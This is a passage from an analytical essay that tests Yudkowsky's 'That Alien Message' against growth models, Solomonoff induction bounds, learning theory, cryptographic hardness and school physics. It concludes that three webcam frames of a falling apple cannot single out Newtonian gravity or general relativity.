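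The Intel half of this is a guess by Yudkowsky, who said himself that he had never worked there. One commenter called it wrong because designers have to simulate a modern chip before they make it, and 1998 computers could not simulate one with hundreds of millions of transistors. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together and that the cost would still be small beside its other spending, but he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. Tim Tyler, whose view Yudkowsky had been criticising, replied that machines and culture had been adding to human intelligence for generations and that progress was already building on itself. Neither side had measurements. Even if the commenter was right, his example shows only that old computers would hold engineers back. The doubling argument depends on much faster computers pushing engineers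 ahead at the same rate, which does not follow from the example.

Hanson objected that factors can encourage one another in a loop without producing accelerating growth. He called the model "extremely stark" because it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models include. Yudkowsky granted part of this in the post. He said that as computing became cheaper, people might run more researchers instead of faster ones, and that he did not expect the scenario to happen. He meant it to illustrate how strong feedback affects a curve.

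### When ideas get harder to find

The premise that each doubling takes the same amount of work has a better-documented problem. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the published version of his paper, Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites a review by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued over those years because the industry used vastly more labour and capital.

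Thorstad argues that even a small decline in productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that fast or clever AI researchers could not avoid this decline, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them.

It is possible to put his figure into the doubling series. At one doubling every two years, the 43 years from 1971 to 2014 contain 21.5 doublings. If the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold over that period, each doubling took about 14% more work than the last, because 1.144 multiplied by itself 21.5 times is 18. The first doubling still takes 2 years. The second needs 14% more work from engineers who are twice as fast, so it takes 2 × 1.144/2 = 1.14 years instead of 1. Each doubling after that takes 57% as long as the one before, where in the original series it took 50%. The total is

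2 / (1 − 0.572) ≈ 4.7 years.

The fall in productivity delays the point of infinite speed by about eight months but does not prevent it, because the engineers' speed grows much faster than the work each doubling requires. After twenty doublings, the next one takes 15 times as much work as the first, but the engineers are a million times faster. Speed would fail to reach infinity in finite time only if each doubling took at least twice as much work as the last, and the historical increase is well below that. Including the fixed 0.2 years per doubling, the engineers take about 8.2 years to become a million times faster.

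The calculation treats one engineer at double speed as equal to two engineers. Yudkowsky would say that this underrates the fast engineer, because ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. If he is right, part of the extra effort since 1971 was lost to people getting in one another's way, and the problems themselves have become harder by less than 14% per doubling. But much of the capital in the industry's effort is equipment, which faster thinking does not speed up. The 14% is also an average over decades when transistors still had plenty of room to shrink. Faster thinking does not help if no improvements are left to find, and Thorstad notes that many forecasters expect Moore's law to end this decade and that most of the others think it has already ended.

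This does not undermine his wider argument that people who predict such extraordinary growth need strong evidence that it would *continue* through many powers of ten. He accepts that an explosion is possible, and between the working paper and the published article he changed his description of its growth assumptions from "implausible" to "undersupported". His example is a famous 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to the world's population and gave an infinite number of people by 2026. Forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100. A hyperbolic curve can fit the early record very well and still fail to predict what follows. The doubling series is supported only by an early record, which comes from engineers whose speed never changed.

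### Faster and cleverer

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good published the better-known argument for a runaway process, which is about intelligence rather than speed. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed every human at such work could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

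Chalmers calls the doubling process a "speed explosion" and says that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, so either could happen without the other. He doesn't count a machine as more intelligent just because it runs faster. He then combines the two by supposing that a machine can, within two subjective years, produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and that its successors can always do the same. Infinitely many generations would then fit into four objective years, and speed and intelligence would both pass every finite level.

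In his figures, the combined version depends heavily on speed. Without the speed-up, each generation takes two years by the wall clock, and a hundredfold gain in intelligence takes 49 generations, or 98 years. (This assumes that one mind can meaningfully be called a hundred times as intelligent as another, and that more intelligent designers do not finish sooner.) With the speed-up, the same 49 generations take less than four years. Even if speed stopped rising at a factor of one million, each new generation would take about a minute.

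The 10%, however, is only an assumption, and the doubling of computer speed does not support it. Thorstad mentions the claim that artificial agents became 33 million times more intelligent over fifty years, and asks what "intelligence" could mean for this to be both true and useful to the argument. Doubling every two years for fifty years makes 25 doublings, and 2²⁵ is about 33 million, so counting speed as intelligence gives this figure. Yudkowsky also objected to confusing the two. He wrote in 2008 that a society of merely faster researchers "dodges the really difficult and interesting part of the problem", and that a chimpanzee could not do in a hundred years what a human does in ninety-five, though the two share 95% of their genes.

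### What a factor of one million means

A mind sped up by a factor of one million experiences a year every 31.6 seconds. An apple takes just under half a second to fall one metre, which is more than five days for that mind. Five seconds of speech lasts 58 days for it.

Light covers about 300 metres in each subjective second, slightly less than sound covers in an ordinary second in air. A signal travelling round the Earth at the speed of light takes 37 subjective hours, so two such minds on different continents could exchange messages but not hold a conversation. The same limit restricts the size of a single mind, which can be no more than 3 metres across if its parts have to exchange signals within a hundredth of a subjective second. At the factor in the 2008 story, light would cover about 5 millimetres in a subjective second, although Yudkowsky's humans would not notice because their light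 is simulated too.

In *What about the Singularity?*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers imagines that his lab builds a human-level AI around noon one Friday and everyone leaves to celebrate without switching it off. He says electronics is six to eight orders of magnitude faster than the brain. A 72-hour weekend would give the machine more than 8,200 subjective years at the lower figure and more than 800,000 at the higher one.

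These are comparisons between components. Kuipers remarks that the brain makes up for slow parts by using a great many at once, so a computer with parts a million times faster does not necessarily think a million times faster. It might need thousands of steps in a row to do what a brain does in one.

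## How much can a few observations reveal in principle?

A mind cannot get more information out of its observations than they contain, however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky accepts this in the commentary to *That Alien Message*. He grants that nobody can expect one more bit to remove more than half of the remaining probability. He also grants that a repetitive message conveys no more than a compressed copy would, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity with which it has zero correlation across the worlds the observer thinks probable.

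The story's signal carries less information than its length suggests because it is repetitive. If each group of 32 bits differs from its neighbour in about 7 places, as the first two groups do, then someone who has read one group learns at most about 24 bits of information from the next, and any further regularity lowers this number.

Zero correlation is a strict condition, and readers of the story disagreed about when it holds. One doubted that anyone could learn anything about the psychology of whoever filmed a falling rock from the film alone. Another listed what might be inferred from it: the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the structure of the camera and, because colour cameras record red, green and blue, the colours its makers see. The first reader answered that all this would still fit a wide range of psychologies. That seems right. A tiny correlation makes information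 available in principle, but collecting it can take a lot of data. If a bit agrees with some hidden yes-or-no fact 51% of the time, it carries about 0.0003 bits of information about that fact, and an observer needs at least 3,500 such bits to determine the fact.

Skill at eliminating hypotheses gives a learner only a limited advantage. A learner who removes half the remaining probability with each bit of data can narrow a billion equally likely hypotheses to one in about 30 bits, while one who removes only a quarter needs about 72. The second learner needs about 2.4 times as many bits however many hypotheses there are. So if reasoners far better than Einstein are possible, most of their advantage must come from considering better hypotheses and knowing what each one predicts.

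### A predictor that considers every program

Yudkowsky's standard for an ideal reasoner is Solomonoff induction, which puts every computable hypothesis on the list. Imagine a computer that can run any program, and write its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, a particular 11-bit program half as often, and so on. The weight of a string of data s is the probability that a program written this way produces output beginning with s:

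M(s) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p whose output begins with s

This is a simplicity prior, since every extra bit of program length halves the weight. To predict the next bit, the method compares the weight of s followed by 1 with the weight of s followed by 0.

Suppose only three programs fit the data so far. One is 10 bits long and prints a 1 next, and the others are 12 and 13 bits long and print a 0. Their weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, so the method gives the next bit an 8/11 chance of being 1. If a 0 arrives, the shortest program drops out, and the other two remain at 2:1. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter credits Solomonoff with uniting Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits, Ockham's preference for simple theories and Bayes's rule.

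Yudkowsky gives a more vivid picture of the same thing. Somebody with infinite computing power simulates every possible universe with simple physics and looks for those that contain an Earth whose stars flicker in the observed order. Whatever these universes tend to have in common, the observer has learned. (Some of the programs would contain thinking beings, which causes problems of its own.)

### The error bound

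The method's performance depends on the length of the shortest program for whatever is producing the data. Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity, or K. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the example of a string of a million 1s. It has a low K because a program to print it needs little more than the number 1,000,000, which can be shortened to 10^6. The text of *Romeo and Juliet* can be compressed a good deal, but it still has a high K because no short rule generates it.

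In 1978 Solomonoff proved that his method makes only a limited amount of error in total, however long the data go on. At each step, let ξ be the probability the method gives to the next bit being 1, and let μ be the probability somebody would give who knew the true process. If the process is computable, then

expected sum of (ξ − μ)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K.

For K = 500, the right-hand side is about 173. Each error larger than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of bits with errors that large is at most about 17,300, even in an endless stream.

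The proof uses the prior's weight on the true process, which is at least about 2^(−K). The method therefore always assigns the data at least that fraction of the probability the true process assigns them. Over the whole future, its logarithmic loss can exceed that of a predictor who knew the true process from the start by at most K bits, or K × ln 2 in natural-logarithm units. An error of size x adds at least 2x² of these units to the excess, so dividing K × ln 2 by 2 gives the bound.

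If the process involves no chance, a predictor that always guesses the likelier bit makes at most about K mistakes, or 500 in the example. Each mistake rules out programs that held at least half of the remaining weight. The true program is never ruled out, and after about K such halvings its weight would be all that is left. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also puts the number of mistakes on the order of K.

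Solomonoff's predictor still works well when the data are noisy. Hutter compares it with a predictor that knows the true process, with each guessing at random according to its own probabilities. If noise causes the predictor that knows the process to make 10,000 mistakes and K is 500, his formula limits Solomonoff's to at most about 3,000 more.

All this strongly supports Yudkowsky's point that the limit need not be low. The first row of the story's first grid has 16,384 bits, so 17,300 bits is barely more than one row and arrives in under five hours.

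### What the bound leaves out

The theorem limits how many large errors the method makes but not when it makes them, so a bound of 17,300 bits does not mean that the first 17,300 bits are enough. If the makers had sent ten thousand grids of a motionless scene before anything moved, an ideal predictor would have predicted them very well throughout and still had all the laws of motion to learn.

It also concerns prediction, and a learner can predict well without finding the true law. Suppose two theories make the same predictions about every bit the learner will ever see, but one is 10 bits shorter. The method gives odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the shorter theory, and those odds never change, even if the longer theory is true. In that case the learner's predictions are excellent but it has the wrong law. This problem is called underdetermination, and more thinking can't solve it.

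Solomonoff induction considers every computable theory before it receives any data, so it would consider a computable version of general relativity from the start, though it wouldn't necessarily favour it. A real reasoner has to think of a theory before considering it, and that may be most of the work.

K depends on which computer runs the programs. A program for one universal machine will run on another if somebody adds a translator, so the two values of K differ by at most the translator's length. This difference hardly matters over very long stretches of data, and Hutter's formulas include it as an unspecified constant, but it can matter a lot in the story, where the mind has only a handful of frames. If the translator takes 2,000 bits, a K of 500 may become 2,500, and the 17,300 bits become 87,000. Someone could even design a machine on which a favourite theory is one bit long. Rathmanner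 and Hutter make the more general point in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that starting probabilities stop mattering in the long run but can have a significant effect in the short run.

Finally, no computer can carry out the method. To calculate M(s), it would need to know which programs will eventually print s, and some run for a long time without showing whether they will print anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine this. A computer could run more programs for longer, and its estimate of M(s) would rise towards the true value, but nobody could tell how close it was. K is uncomputable too, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* that compressing a file with an ordinary program such as gzip gives a useful upper limit on it. Comparing how well two DNA sequences compress together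 and separately, for example, gives a good measure of how similar they are.

### Where the 500 bits came from

The figure of 500 bits for the laws of physics comes from Yudkowsky's blog post *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008), a sequel to the story. He imagines a program that simulates the entire universe, with all its quantum branches. He puts its length at 500 bits, or however many it takes to write down the equations of the true physical laws. He gives no calculation and does not present the number as more than a placeholder. Later in the post, he uses 400 bits for an imaginary universe with laws "as compact as our own".

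An estimate of 500 bits is probably too low for the physics people know now. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, says that the standard model of particle physics has about 20 unexplained parameters that physicists have to measure. Six significant figures take about 20 bits, so 20 parameters at that precision take about 400 bits. The remaining 100 bits, about twelve characters of ordinary text, would have to hold all the equations, and the standard model does not include gravity. Written equations also assume the reader knows what a derivative is, which a program may have to define. Yudkowsky could answer that he meant the *true* laws, which may turn out to explain the parameters.

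The error hardly matters to his argument. If the laws take 10,000 bits to describe, the bound rises from 173 to about 3,470, and errors above 0.1 can occur on at most 347,000 bits, or 8% of one grid. Rathmanner and Hutter report a version of the theorem for laws whose constants can take any value on a continuous scale. In that version, the limit on total error grows, but only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

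### Describing the camera as well as the laws

However, K has to cover everything that shapes the data, and the laws of physics are only part of that. A learner watching a video receives a list of numbers. To get from the laws of physics to those numbers, a program also needs bridge rules, which specify that there is a camera, how the camera turns light into numbers, what is in front of it and where in the universe this is happening.

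Hutter calls a theory *complete* only if it includes instructions for finding the observer, and he compares theories by the combined length of their description of the universe and these instructions. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) describes the instructions as a way to extract our experience from the computed universe.

Sometimes specifying the observer's location takes very little information. When astronomers stopped putting the Earth at the centre of the universe, their theory became simpler, but they now had to specify which of the planets we live on. With eight planets, that takes three bits. At the other extreme, Hutter considers writing out all the whole numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100 and so on). A very short program can print the resulting string, which contains every finite pattern, including a complete record of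 our universe. But directions to that record are as long as the record itself, so nobody can predict anything with the program, even though it looks like a theory of everything.

Yudkowsky himself says that specifying the location can take far more information than specifying the laws. He writes in *Complexity and Intelligence* that finding the Earth in a universe with all its quantum branches takes about as much information as listing the positions of all the Earth's atoms. Arbital also describes the Earth as much more complex than the laws that produced it. But a learner only has to account for its own data, not pick out the exact Earth. That never takes a description much longer than the data, since a program could just list them.

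K also depends on how much detail the hypothesis includes. A hypothesis may specify every dent in every object, or give only the probabilities of different scenes and leave the dents to chance. The second kind is much shorter, but the theorem then compares the learner with somebody who knows only those probabilities and can't predict the dents either. A small K obtained this way doesn't mean the learner knows much about the particular scene.

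People who have argued about the falling apple disagree about how long the bridge rules are. Some think these rules, which have to describe the camera, the planet and the existence of apples, take far more bits than gravity. Since the prior penalizes every bit equally, an ideal reasoner might then prefer laws more complicated than Newton's if they allowed simpler bridge rules. Others think a learner may need a hundred or a thousand ideas, each about as complicated as Newtonian mechanics. These might come to a few megabytes, which a video camera supplies very quickly.

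Both sides could be right, because a few megabytes is small for a video but enormous compared with the laws of physics. If K is one megabyte, or 8 million bits, the bound allows errors above 0.1 on up to about 277 million bits, the contents of 66 of the story's grids. At one grid every ten years, the humans would wait about 650 years for that much data. The bound is only an upper limit, so they might do far better, but the theorem no longer guarantees them anything from the first few grids.

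Learning physics depends on how much the laws shorten the description of what the learner sees. Suppose a law of motion takes 300 bits to state and saves 10 bits per frame in describing one object's position. After 30 frames, it has saved as many bits as it took to state. If a hundred objects obey the same law, it saves more than that in the first frame that shows them moving. A more elaborate law that takes another 50 bits and makes the same predictions always gives a longer total description, however many frames the learner sees. The length of the bridge rules doesn't affect this comparison if both theories need the same camera in the same place, because the rules add the same amount to each. Their length does matter when the rival is a shallow description, such as "this patch moves down the screen", which requires no description of a planet and very little of a camera.

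Yudkowsky also argues that observation has a limited role. A mind with unlimited computing power could work out all the mathematics it wanted without observing anything, by simulating whole universes and studying them. In *Complexity and Intelligence* he says that looking at the real stars is useful for finding out where you are, but not for learning new mathematics. This supports his claim that people who had never seen a moving ball could still invent calculus. It also implies that if a learner can list the possible laws without observation, it will use most of the bits it collects to find its place in a universe governed by one of them.

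### How many independent examples?

Learning theorists often ask how many examples a learner must see before it can trust a rule that has fitted all of them. The standard textbook answer starts with a finite list of hypotheses H, one of which is exactly right, and examples that come independently from the same source. A rule that is wrong in more than a fraction e of cases gets through one example with probability at most 1 − e, and through n examples with probability at most (1 − e)ⁿ. The chance that *any* bad rule on the list gets through all n is at most |H| times that, where |H| is the number of hypotheses. To keep this chance below d, it is enough to have

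n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e.

There are 2⁵⁰⁰ hypotheses of 500 bits each. With an error rate of 1% and a 1% chance of failure (e = d = 0.01), the formula gives (346.6 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 35,000 examples. That is very few, given that there are more hypotheses than atoms in the observable universe. But these are examples, not bits, and if each grid in the story counted as one example, the humans would have to wait 350,000 years.

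Neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic reading applies neatly to a film of one scene, because its frames are not independent. Each is nearly a copy of the last, so 35,000 frames of the same room may provide only as much information as a handful of separate examples. The formula also guarantees success only on more cases from the same source. It doesn't guarantee that someone who has watched one room can predict what happens in other rooms, let alone the orbits of planets.

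In another way, the formula overestimates how many examples a learner needs. It allows for bad rules that go wrong only slightly more than 1% of the time, which take many examples to expose. A physical theory that predicts a whole picture can fail much sooner. In the story, the cellular automata that fitted the entire first grid fail within 128 bits of the second. The number of examples needed depends on how much the rival theories' predictions differ, and the formula is based on the case where they barely differ.

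### No free lunch

A more sweeping objection comes from the mathematician David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem for learning. If all possible outcomes for the unseen data are equally likely, every learner does equally well on them on average. The students in the story, for example, look at 32 rows and predict the other 224. For every possible continuation in which the next bit is 1, there is another that is identical except that the next bit is 0. If all continuations are equally likely, even the most brilliant student is right only half the time on average, the same as someone guessing by coin flip.

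Equal weighting is the assumption that fails for video. Almost all possible grids are pure noise. Fewer than one in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the grid itself, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them. The story's grid could shrink by about a million bits if its neighbouring groups continue to match as well as the first ones do. Film of any ordinary scene is just as untypical, because it has large patches of similar colour that change little from one frame to the next.

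The objection is still partly right, because the theorem shows that data never favour one continuation over another without a prior. The preference for simple laws therefore has to come from the learner. Solomonoff induction makes this assumption explicit, and Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that any predictor that beats the ideal one in some environment must do worse than it in another. Yudkowsky's humans assume that the laws are simple, as do real scientists, who have had much success with this assumption. But simplicity depends on the machine or language used to define it, and the theorem doesn't show which one to choose.

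### From the ideal reasoner to one that can run

The results so far assume unlimited computing time, which no real learner has. Hutter has tried to connect these results to real learners. His agent AIXI, based on Solomonoff induction, weighs every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reasons as Solomonoff induction. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and stops each one after t steps. Its computing time per decision grows roughly as t × 2^l.

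A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would take 40,000 years to spend a single step on each 100-bit program, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ programs of 500 bits. Thinking faster helps little. The speed-up in the 2008 story, a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁰, would cut the 40,000 years to 21 seconds, but the search would take 40,000 years again if the programs were 36 bits longer. A millionfold speed-up allows for programs 20 bits longer in the same time. Brute-force speed therefore cannot close the gap between a feasible reasoner and the ideal one, and a fast mind needs good ways of guessing which programs to try.

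In the comments on *That Alien Message*, one reader asked to see whether AIXItl could derive anything like modern physics from a few pictures. He thought the uncomputable versions would have no advantage here. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that could do this would mean the end of humanity unless somebody had already made it friendly. Both seem to have overlooked AIXItl's computing time, which grows as 2^l, where l is the maximum length of the programs it considers. On any computer people could build now, AIXItl would fail the test without endangering anyone, and we would learn nothing about cleverer methods from its failure.

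Cryptography gives strong reasons to think that no clever method can always find the short program without trying them all. A generator can turn a secret key of 256 bits into an endless stream of bits that look random. The whole program, key included, might take a few thousand bits, so K is small and Solomonoff's theorem applies. About 300 bits of output rule out practically every wrong key, so at the story's rate of one bit a second, the ideal reasoner would know the key within minutes and would predict everything afterwards.

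A reasoner with feasible computing power would have all the information it needs but couldn't use it. There are about 10⁷⁷ keys, and if the generator is as good as cryptographers believe, nobody can do much better than trying them one by one. Even the speed-up in the story would reduce the 256-bit search by only 36 bits.

In 1989, Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that if certain cryptographic problems are hard, such as factoring very large numbers, then no efficient method can learn every small logical formula from examples, even well enough to predict slightly better than chance. The same holds for finite automata, which are simple machines with a limited number of internal states. The hardness of these problems is unproved, but banks and governments rely on it every day. The theorem means that the simplicity of a law does not guarantee that anyone can find it.

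### Is physics encrypted?

Defenders of the story can reply that real physics is neither random nor encrypted. Kearns and Valiant proved that there are formulas no efficient learner can learn, but not that the laws behind a film of moving objects are among them. In an encrypted stream, changing one bit of the key scrambles everything, so no partial guess at the key does better than any other. In an ordinary scene, someone who notices only that neighbouring cells are alike can already predict a little, and can predict more after finding the rows. Each partial success helps with the next, which is how the analysts in the story get from repetition to a grid and from the grid to objects in space. Humans found Newton's laws and general relativity with brains that could not search through even all the 100-bit programs.

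The reply is a strong answer to the worry that learning physics from observation might be hopeless in general, though the history of science had already made that hard to believe. Yudkowsky also has his physicists take heart from the fact that cryptographers "have unraveled shorter messages deliberately obscured", but this is less encouraging than it sounds. Cryptographers have broken short messages when the cipher was bad or when they had outside clues about what the messages said. A longer message would not help them against a good modern cipher with a random key.

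Even without encryption, some parts of nature are hard to figure out. Some physical processes are chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting conditions soon produce completely different results, and others happen inside objects where no camera can see them. Compression also hides many of the helpful regularities in video, and a feasible mind may never see them if its makers encrypt the channel.

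How much a feasible mind could deduce therefore depends on the particular data and on which shortcuts exist, and we can learn little about either from the theorems. Contests in which people and machines try to decode unfamiliar data provide better evidence about this than any bound.

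## Could three frames of a falling apple lead to general relativity?

The falling apple example is specific enough to check with school physics. In Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message*, a superintelligence watches a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, general relativity is "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics, but "still a hypothesis under direct consideration". Yudkowsky adds that the superintelligence might guess the theory from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

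### Considering a theory and favouring it

Yudkowsky claims only that the machine would consider general relativity, and it is hard to say what "consider" means here. Solomonoff induction includes the theory among its hypotheses from the start, so it would not need to see the apple first. A monkey at a typewriter could also produce Einstein's equations eventually, but nobody would say it had considered them.

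Yudkowsky offers a stricter standard in another post, *Einstein's Arrogance*. He argues that a brain can't single out a correct 10-bit hypothesis without at least 10 bits of evidence, even if the result feels like a hunch. By this standard, a machine that considers general relativity by the third frame must already have most of the evidence it needs to identify the theory. A machine that can consider a billion theories at once needs about 30 fewer bits, because it doesn't have to narrow the field to one. The remaining bits have to come from the frames or from a prior that already favours theories of this kind.

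### What the frames contain

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and each pixel covers 1 mm at the apple's distance. The apple speeds up as it falls, so it moves further between the second and third frames than between the first and second. The difference is

g × (1/30)² = 9.8/900 ≈ 0.011 m,

or about 11 pixels. If the apple drops 20 pixels in the first interval, it drops 31 in the next.

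To calculate this difference, the machine takes the first position, subtracts twice the second and adds the third. If it can locate the apple to within half a pixel in each frame, the errors combine to about 1.2 pixels, so its estimate of the acceleration is accurate to within roughly 10%. If the machine initially assigned equal probability to every value between −500 and 500 pixels, and the frames narrow this to a range 4 pixels wide, they have supplied only about 8 bits of information.

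Three positions don't even show that the apple's acceleration is constant, because a parabola can pass through any three points. The machine needs a fourth frame to test whether it is constant, or another clue, such as motion blur that shows the apple's speed within each frame. The more modest claim that one or two frames would be enough for Galileo's law of falling bodies is wrong if it refers to motion alone, because two positions don't show acceleration.

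The machine doesn't know how big the apple is, either. *Quantifying Motion Excitation for Metric Scale Observability in Monocular Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2026) explains that a single camera shows motion only up to an unknown scale, which also affects velocities and accelerations. An apple twice as wide and twice as far away, falling with twice the acceleration, would produce the same pixels. People who measure gravity from video set the scale using something they already know. *On Parameters of Nonlinear Scalar Dynamics from Video* (2026) converts pixels to metres using the ball's diameter, 6.7 cm, and warns that the result is biased if the ball's distance from the camera changes. *Gravity as a Reference for Estimating a Person's Height from Video* (2019) does the reverse, using the known strength of gravity to work out how tall a jumping person is. *MonoPhysics* (2026) recovers the scale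 from the motion itself, but only by fitting the video to a simulation whose physics its programmers supplied.

Very different laws predict the same 11 pixels. This is a worse problem than the missing scale, because the form of a law does not depend on the unit of length.

| Explanation | Predicted change in displacement | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Objects simply accelerate downwards at a fixed rate | 11 pixels | A slower fall on a mountain top |
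| The room is inside a rocket with steady thrust | 11 pixels | Apples that converge as they fall |
| Newtonian gravity, with a planet out of shot | 11 pixels, changing by 3 millionths of a pixel per metre of height | Mercury's orbit |
| General relativity, with the same planet | The same as Newton's to about 10⁻¹⁵ of a pixel | No confirmed observation so far |
| An animator drew the apple | Whatever the animator liked | Almost nothing in the video |

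Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with distance from the Earth's centre, but only by 3 parts in 10 million over one metre. Relativistic corrections over a height h are of order gh/c², where c is the speed of light. For one metre this is about 10⁻¹⁶. The machine would need to average webcam measurements from around 10³⁰ drops to detect such an effect, even with no other source of error.

Physicists can detect corrections this small with clocks, but a webcam can't record them. *A lab-based test of the gravitational redshift with a miniature clock network* (2022) mentions a comparison between two clocks, one 30 cm above the other, where gh/c² is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. In another experiment, physicists measured the change in clock rate across a millimetre-high cloud of atoms with a precision of 7.6 × 10⁻²¹.

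### titotal's analysis

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal criticized the passage at length. He took it to mean that the machine would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames of an apple, and general relativity a fairly high one after a frame of an apple and a frame of grass. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky might have meant something weaker, but thought that phrases such as "dominant hypothesis" implied a deduction. His reading is fair to Yudkowsky's claim about Newton but too strong for the one about Einstein, because "might guess" doesn't specify how probable the machine would consider the theory.

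titotal's main objection is that the video contains no sign that masses attract each other. He imagines two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart. With G for Newton's gravitational constant, the force between them is

F = G × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² N.

Dividing the force by an apple's mass gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². If nothing else acted on them, the apples would meet after about 30 hours. titotal got five days because he used 2 × 10⁻¹² for both the force and the acceleration, apparently forgetting to divide by the mass. The correction doesn't change his conclusion, since each apple still moves only about 1.3 nanometres in ten seconds, roughly a millionth of a pixel. He estimates the force of a gentle breeze on an apple at 0.02 N, which is 7 billion times the gravitational pull. Averaging over many videos may not remove the breeze's effect, because two apples side by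 side can alter the airflow between them. Henry Cavendish needed purpose-built apparatus to measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory.

The apples' converging paths are a better clue to gravity than their mutual pull. Each apple falls towards the Earth's centre, so their paths are not quite parallel, and they draw together by about 80 nanometres for every metre they fall. That is about 14,000 times more than their mutual pull would bring them together in the same time, and it would show that the room was near a planet and not in a rocket with steady thrust. In general relativity, this convergence is an effect of spacetime curvature, but it is still less than a ten-thousandth of a pixel.

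titotal goes further and says that two apples falling side by side, without visibly approaching each other, are evidence against Newtonian gravity. This does not follow. Newton's theory with a planet out of shot predicts that nobody will see them approach, so seeing no approach cannot lower its probability. His better argument concerns the planet, which has to be some 25 powers of ten heavier than anything in the picture. He thinks Ockham's razor counts heavily against such an object. One reader replied that any reasoner would expect the world to continue beyond the edge of the frame, and would soon think of planets once it had thought of attraction.

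The reader has the stronger argument here, because a simplicity prior penalises long descriptions, not large objects. Saying that a body is 10²⁵ times heavier than an apple takes only a few more bits than saying it is ten times heavier. But explanations that don't need a planet are even shorter. A force that the floor exerts on everything would fit the frames, and so would a rule that unsupported objects accelerate. titotal is right that the machine has no reason to prefer Newton's theory to these.

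His suggestion of an accelerating spaceship helps Yudkowsky's case more than he seems to notice. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that somebody in a closed room cannot distinguish gravity from acceleration. A machine that compared the rocket with the planet and found no difference would have had one of Einstein's main ideas. It would need to see more than one object, though. If everything in the room falls with the same acceleration, whatever its mass and material, the rocket is an attractive explanation. A single apple shows only how that apple falls, and as a reader of titotal's post pointed out, the machine can't even rule out that the apple is something like a helium balloon.

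### The blade of grass

Yudkowsky does not explain why grass would help. The best argument that it would is probably its contrast with the apple. A blade of grass held up by the ground bends under its own weight, while a freely falling apple is under no such strain. In general relativity, the falling apple moves naturally, and the ground pushes the grass away from that natural motion. Someone who noticed the difference might look for a theory in which falling needs no force.

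However, the shape of a blade depends only on a combination of quantities. If w is its weight per unit length, L its length and B its resistance to bending, the amount of droop depends on

w × L³ / B.

A blade of grass bends into the same curve if gravity and the blade's stiffness both double. titotal lists the unknowns: the density and mass of the grass, and the internal forces that keep it upright, which depend on cell structures that no webcam can capture. The blade may also have grown curved, or the wind may be bending it. One still picture can't rule these out, so it doesn't even establish that there is a downward force, although several blades with similar shapes would suggest one.

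### Do light and the picture's origin help?

Several readers thought titotal had concentrated on the least informative part of the video, since the motion supplies about 8 bits while each frame contains millions. Shading shows that the apple is a solid object, probably from a single frame, whereas titotal had suggested using two frames in which the apple turns slightly. Shadows show where the light comes from and how wide its source is. Any drops of water on the apple bend the light passing through them. One reader proposed a route from these effects to Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, then to special relativity, and then to general relativity.

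The early part of this reply is convincing, because a very good reasoner could learn a lot about shapes, surfaces and lamps from one picture. The route to relativity is much less convincing. Light crosses a metre in about 3 nanoseconds, and the interval between frames is 10 million times longer, so in the video light seems to arrive instantly. Gravity bends light too, but a horizontal ray crossing one metre falls by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ m, far less than the width of a proton. The water drops show the angles at which light bends, but both a wave theory and a particle theory can explain those angles. Newton explained refraction with particles that travel faster in water, whereas in the wave theory light travels slower in water.

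Colour is a similar problem, because a webcam records only three numbers for each pixel, and each number adds up the light across a broad band of wavelengths. Many different spectra give the same three numbers, so the machine can't recover the exact curve of a hot lamp's glow or the fine lines that reveal chemical elements. Another reader argued that if the camera could see ultraviolet, the machine could discover quantum theory from that curve, as physicists did around 1900. But those physicists had measured how the glow changed with wavelength and temperature, and three frames of an apple under one lamp provide neither measurement. Even if the machine discovered quantum theory, it would still be a long way from a theory of gravity.

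titotal ended his post with a trick. He had shown his readers an apple and a field of grass and invited them to work out how a machine might deduce general relativity from the pictures. Both were computer graphics, and neither program contained Newton's gravity or Einstein's. He used this to argue that the machine must take seriously any physics that somebody could program. A simulator who wanted a falling apple would choose the simplest rules that looked right.

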